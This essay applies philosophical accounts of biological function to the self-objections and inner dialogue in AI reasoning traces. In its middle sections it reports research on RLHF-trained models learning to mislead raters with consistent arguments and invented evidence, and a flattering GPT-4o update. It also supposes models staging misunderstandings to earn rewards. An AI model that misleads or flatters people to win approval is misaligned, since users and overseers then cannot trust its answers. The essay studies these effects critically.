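In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function. Ruth Millikan gave a more exact account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things and what those things did helps explain why they were copied.

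On Millikan's account, a thing can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few ever do. So Kang and colleagues' finding that reflection after a first answer rarely changes it does not prove that such reflection has no function. A thing can also fail at its function, and a heart that does not pump is defective because pumping is what hearts are for. Likewise, if "wait" is there to catch errors, it is still a check when it misses one, though a failed one.

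Reinforcement learning is similar enough to selection for this account to apply, because a trained model's traces contain objections partly as a result of how earlier attempts turned out. The function of the objections is to catch mistakes if those attempts succeeded because an objection caught one. If the attempts succeeded for some other reason, the objections are a by-product with no function, like the noise the heart makes.

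Kim and colleagues conclude that social reasoning emerges in training because it consistently leads to correct answers, and that it does not seem to be "merely stylistic". Their training curves cannot confirm this, because the curves could look the same if dialogue became more common only because it accompanied something else that led to correct answers.

Researchers could test the claim by repeating the Countdown training but hiding each finished objection from the model while it generates later tokens. The objection would stay in the trace but could not affect what came after it. If objections still became common just as quickly, their effects on later text could not be the reason. If they became common only in the ordinary run, the effects of earlier objections would help explain the later ones. A third run would need to hide the same amount of other text, since hiding any text might harm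 the model.

The best existing evidence that inner dialogue has a function comes from Kou and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning made "wait" a better sign of errors in OLMo-3. There would be no particular reason for this if the word were merely a by-product of some other change. In their small Qwen model, however, the word disappeared as accuracy rose, so it evidently had no function that training preserved. Inner dialogue may therefore have a function in some models but not others.

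The function of perspective shifts may also change during training. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) that a trait's function depends on why selection has maintained it recently, so a trait can lose its function. Perspective shifts declined after about step 160 of the Countdown run. They may have helped while the model was still looking for a method and become unnecessary once it had one. Or perhaps they never helped, but accompanied something that did until training separated the two. Preventing the model from changing approach at step 120 and again at step 250 would help distinguish these possibilities. If the shifts were once useful, accuracy should fall much more at step 120 than at step 250.

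R1's style has a more mixed history, because DeepSeek began training with example traces chosen to read naturally. DeepSeek's paper on R1 also describes a reward for keeping each trace in one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the traces easier to read. On Wright's account, the function of using a single language is to help the reader, and this is also true, to some extent, of the conversational style. Later training could have given that style a second function, catching errors.

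Not everyone accepts that function depends on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact replica of him. On Millikan's account, no part of the replica has a function, because nothing in it is a copy that earlier successes helped to produce. Many people find it hard to believe that the replica's heart is not for pumping. Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) instead defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. To find dialogue's function in this sense, one would study the finished model and could ignore its training.

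Cummins's approach seems better for deciding whether a model reasons. If chance had produced a model with exactly R1's parameters, it would write the same traces and solve the same problems, so it would be strange to say that only one of the two reasoned. Training history is still useful evidence of what the dialogue is likely to do on untested problems.

Even if a process has the function of catching errors, it may not be reasoning from several perspectives. The perspectives themselves have a function only if errors are caught because a different viewpoint opposed the first one. If a plain check in the same voice would have worked as well, the function belongs to the checking.

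### Correct answers and satisfied readers

What the dialogue is likely to do depends on what training rewarded. Suppose that a share a of a model's answers is right, and that human raters approve a share u of the right answers and a share v of the wrong ones. The share of all answers they approve is

au + (1 − a)v

Increasing v raises approval without improving any answer. Suppose a is 0.5, u is 0.8 and v is 0.4. One kind of dialogue catches errors and raises a to 0.6. Another only reassures the reader, by appearing to consider every side, and raises v to 0.6.

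| | Answers correct | Answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 50% | 60% |
| Dialogue that catches errors | 60% | 64% |
| Dialogue that only reassures | 50% | 70% |

Rewarding correctness favours dialogue that catches errors. Rewarding approval is dangerous mainly where raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, because it then favours dialogue that reassures. If raters can check the answers properly, rewarding approval also favours catching errors. Suppose the error-catching dialogue is right 60% of the time and the reassuring one 50%. If raters approve 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and reassurance raises approval of wrong answers only to 10%, then overall approval is 59% for the error-catching dialogue and 52.5% for the reassuring one.

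Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in older, small models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict human judgements. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to judge each answer. Training with a reward based on general human preferences raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming experiment, the corresponding share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

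Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted the raters. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing, but the arguments did not become more like a debate. A reward for approval can therefore remove visible disagreement as well as add it, depending on what impresses the raters. The experiment supports the general worry about approval, but it is not an example of a model learning to stage balanced thought.

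Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness alone. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, but their arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing. In the printed examples, the model states its answer first and then argues for it. The argument therefore cannot help the model find the answer, and rewarding the answer gives the argument no function. By contrast, a reasoning trace comes before the final answer, so an objection in it can affect that answer, and a reward for correctness can favour objections that help the model get it right.

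But the experiment on long passages has serious faults. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passages. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model learned to choose the same letter nearly every time.

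They then repeated the experiment with the full passages and a newer model, which wrote out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although the reward still came from a model of human preferences. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters, but their results suggest that a reward for approval can favour correct answers when the model and its judge both have the information they need.

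Chandna and colleagues still accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

R1's training did less to make its reasoning traces pleasing to users. According to DeepSeek's paper, later training included a reward for helpfulness, but applied it only to the final response to avoid interfering with the reasoning. For mathematics and programming, the main reward depended on answers that a program could check. This is a reason to expect R1's objections to its own reasoning to be useful in those subjects, at least where they affect the answer.

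It is a much weaker reason on questions about policy or ethics, which have no answer key. To reach the sea, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which works on a dark beach but may lead them to a road on a lit one. A model may likewise raise the same kinds of objections to a tax law as to a solution of an integral, although no reward ever depended on whether its objections to tax laws were good.

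### Dialogue that began with other people

Another reply is that the dialogue can be the model's own even though it came from outside. Vygotsky held that a child's inner speech begins as talk with other people. Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) apply his theory to AI in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They argue that robust reasoning is internalised social interaction, and that an agent can learn to think by first learning to interact. If a child's inner critic is her own even though she learned it from others, a model's could be too.

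Musat and colleagues' argument is mainly a proposal for how developers should train models, and it conflicts with the claim by Evans and colleagues that optimisation pressure alone is enough. Musat and colleagues think that giving a model a critic's role does not make it a good critic. They expect that, without training on serious disputes, its inner critic would agree as readily as a flatterer. In their view, a model that had learned only from scores would lack the experience that makes inner dialogue useful.

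Musat and colleagues support this with a figure from *Collaborative Reasoner* (Ni, Desai and colleagues, 2025), in which models solved problems in conversation with a partner. They write that training on such disagreements improved reasoning by up to 29% more than solitary chains of thought, and that this "validates" their position. The figure matches the abstract Meta published in April 2025, which gives gains of up to 29.4% over a single model's chain of thought. But Musat and colleagues cite the later conference version, where the largest gain is 16.7 percentage points. That version compares the method with a model fine-tuned on chains of thought, which is a fairer comparison because both models have had extra training.

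Both numbers are the best results among several tasks and models, and they measure how well agents solve problems while talking to each other. To show internalisation, a model would have to reason better alone after learning to argue with others. Ni and colleagues also found that, before this training, models working together failed on problems they could solve alone, so pretraining on many human conversations had evidently not made them good at collaborating.

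To test their hypothesis, Musat and colleagues propose training some agents on ordinary chains of thought and others on traces from real disputes between agents, then testing both groups on unfamiliar tasks. They would give up the hypothesis if the first group did as well as the second. Kim's comparison of dialogue and monologue resembles this test, but one model wrote all the characters' lines, so the dialogue did not come from a real dispute between agents.

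They also want developers to reward the quality of the interaction, such as how well agents repair misunderstandings, along with success at the shared task. That would bring back the problem with approval. If a judge rewards signs of repair, training favours producing those signs, and models could learn to create small misunderstandings to repair.

### Being answered

The comparison with children is weakest on how each learns. When a child says that the moon is following the car, someone answers that claim. She can ask why, and the other person can insist. A model in pre-training predicts conversations it is not part of, and its predictions do not change what anyone says next.

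Overhearing can be a poor way to learn. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers, while babies who got the same material from recordings did not. But Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found in *Learning Words through Overhearing* (2001) that children aged about two and a half learned new words equally well whether an adult was speaking to them or to someone else. Perhaps interaction matters most before a child can follow what others are saying. Neither study was about learning to argue, so both give only limited support to either side.

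Reinforcement learning does respond to what the model itself has written, but it provides very little information. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit. The Countdown run had 250 steps with 512 attempts each, so its marks for correctness carried at most 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes, about as much as six pages of plain text. They also did not show which line was wrong. Such marks can make one existing way of writing more common than another, but they could hardly teach a model to hold a discussion from scratch. Evans and colleagues compare RLHF to a parent correcting a child, but the comparison fits only if the parent does no more than nod or shake their head.

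Some newer training methods are closer to conversation. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every participant in multi-turn conversations, both cooperative and competitive, and learns from the outcomes. The model gets replies that depend on what it says. But the replies come from the same network, so they are unlikely to correct a misconception the network has learned.

None of this shows that a model's inner dialogue is merely borrowed. If someone taught herself arithmetic from a workbook, with only the answers at the back for feedback, she would still be the one checking her sums. But she would have had no practice in deciding when an objection is good enough to change her mind. Models seem to lack this practice too. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, when a user asked "Are you sure?", a model could reason its way to the right answer and then give a different one.
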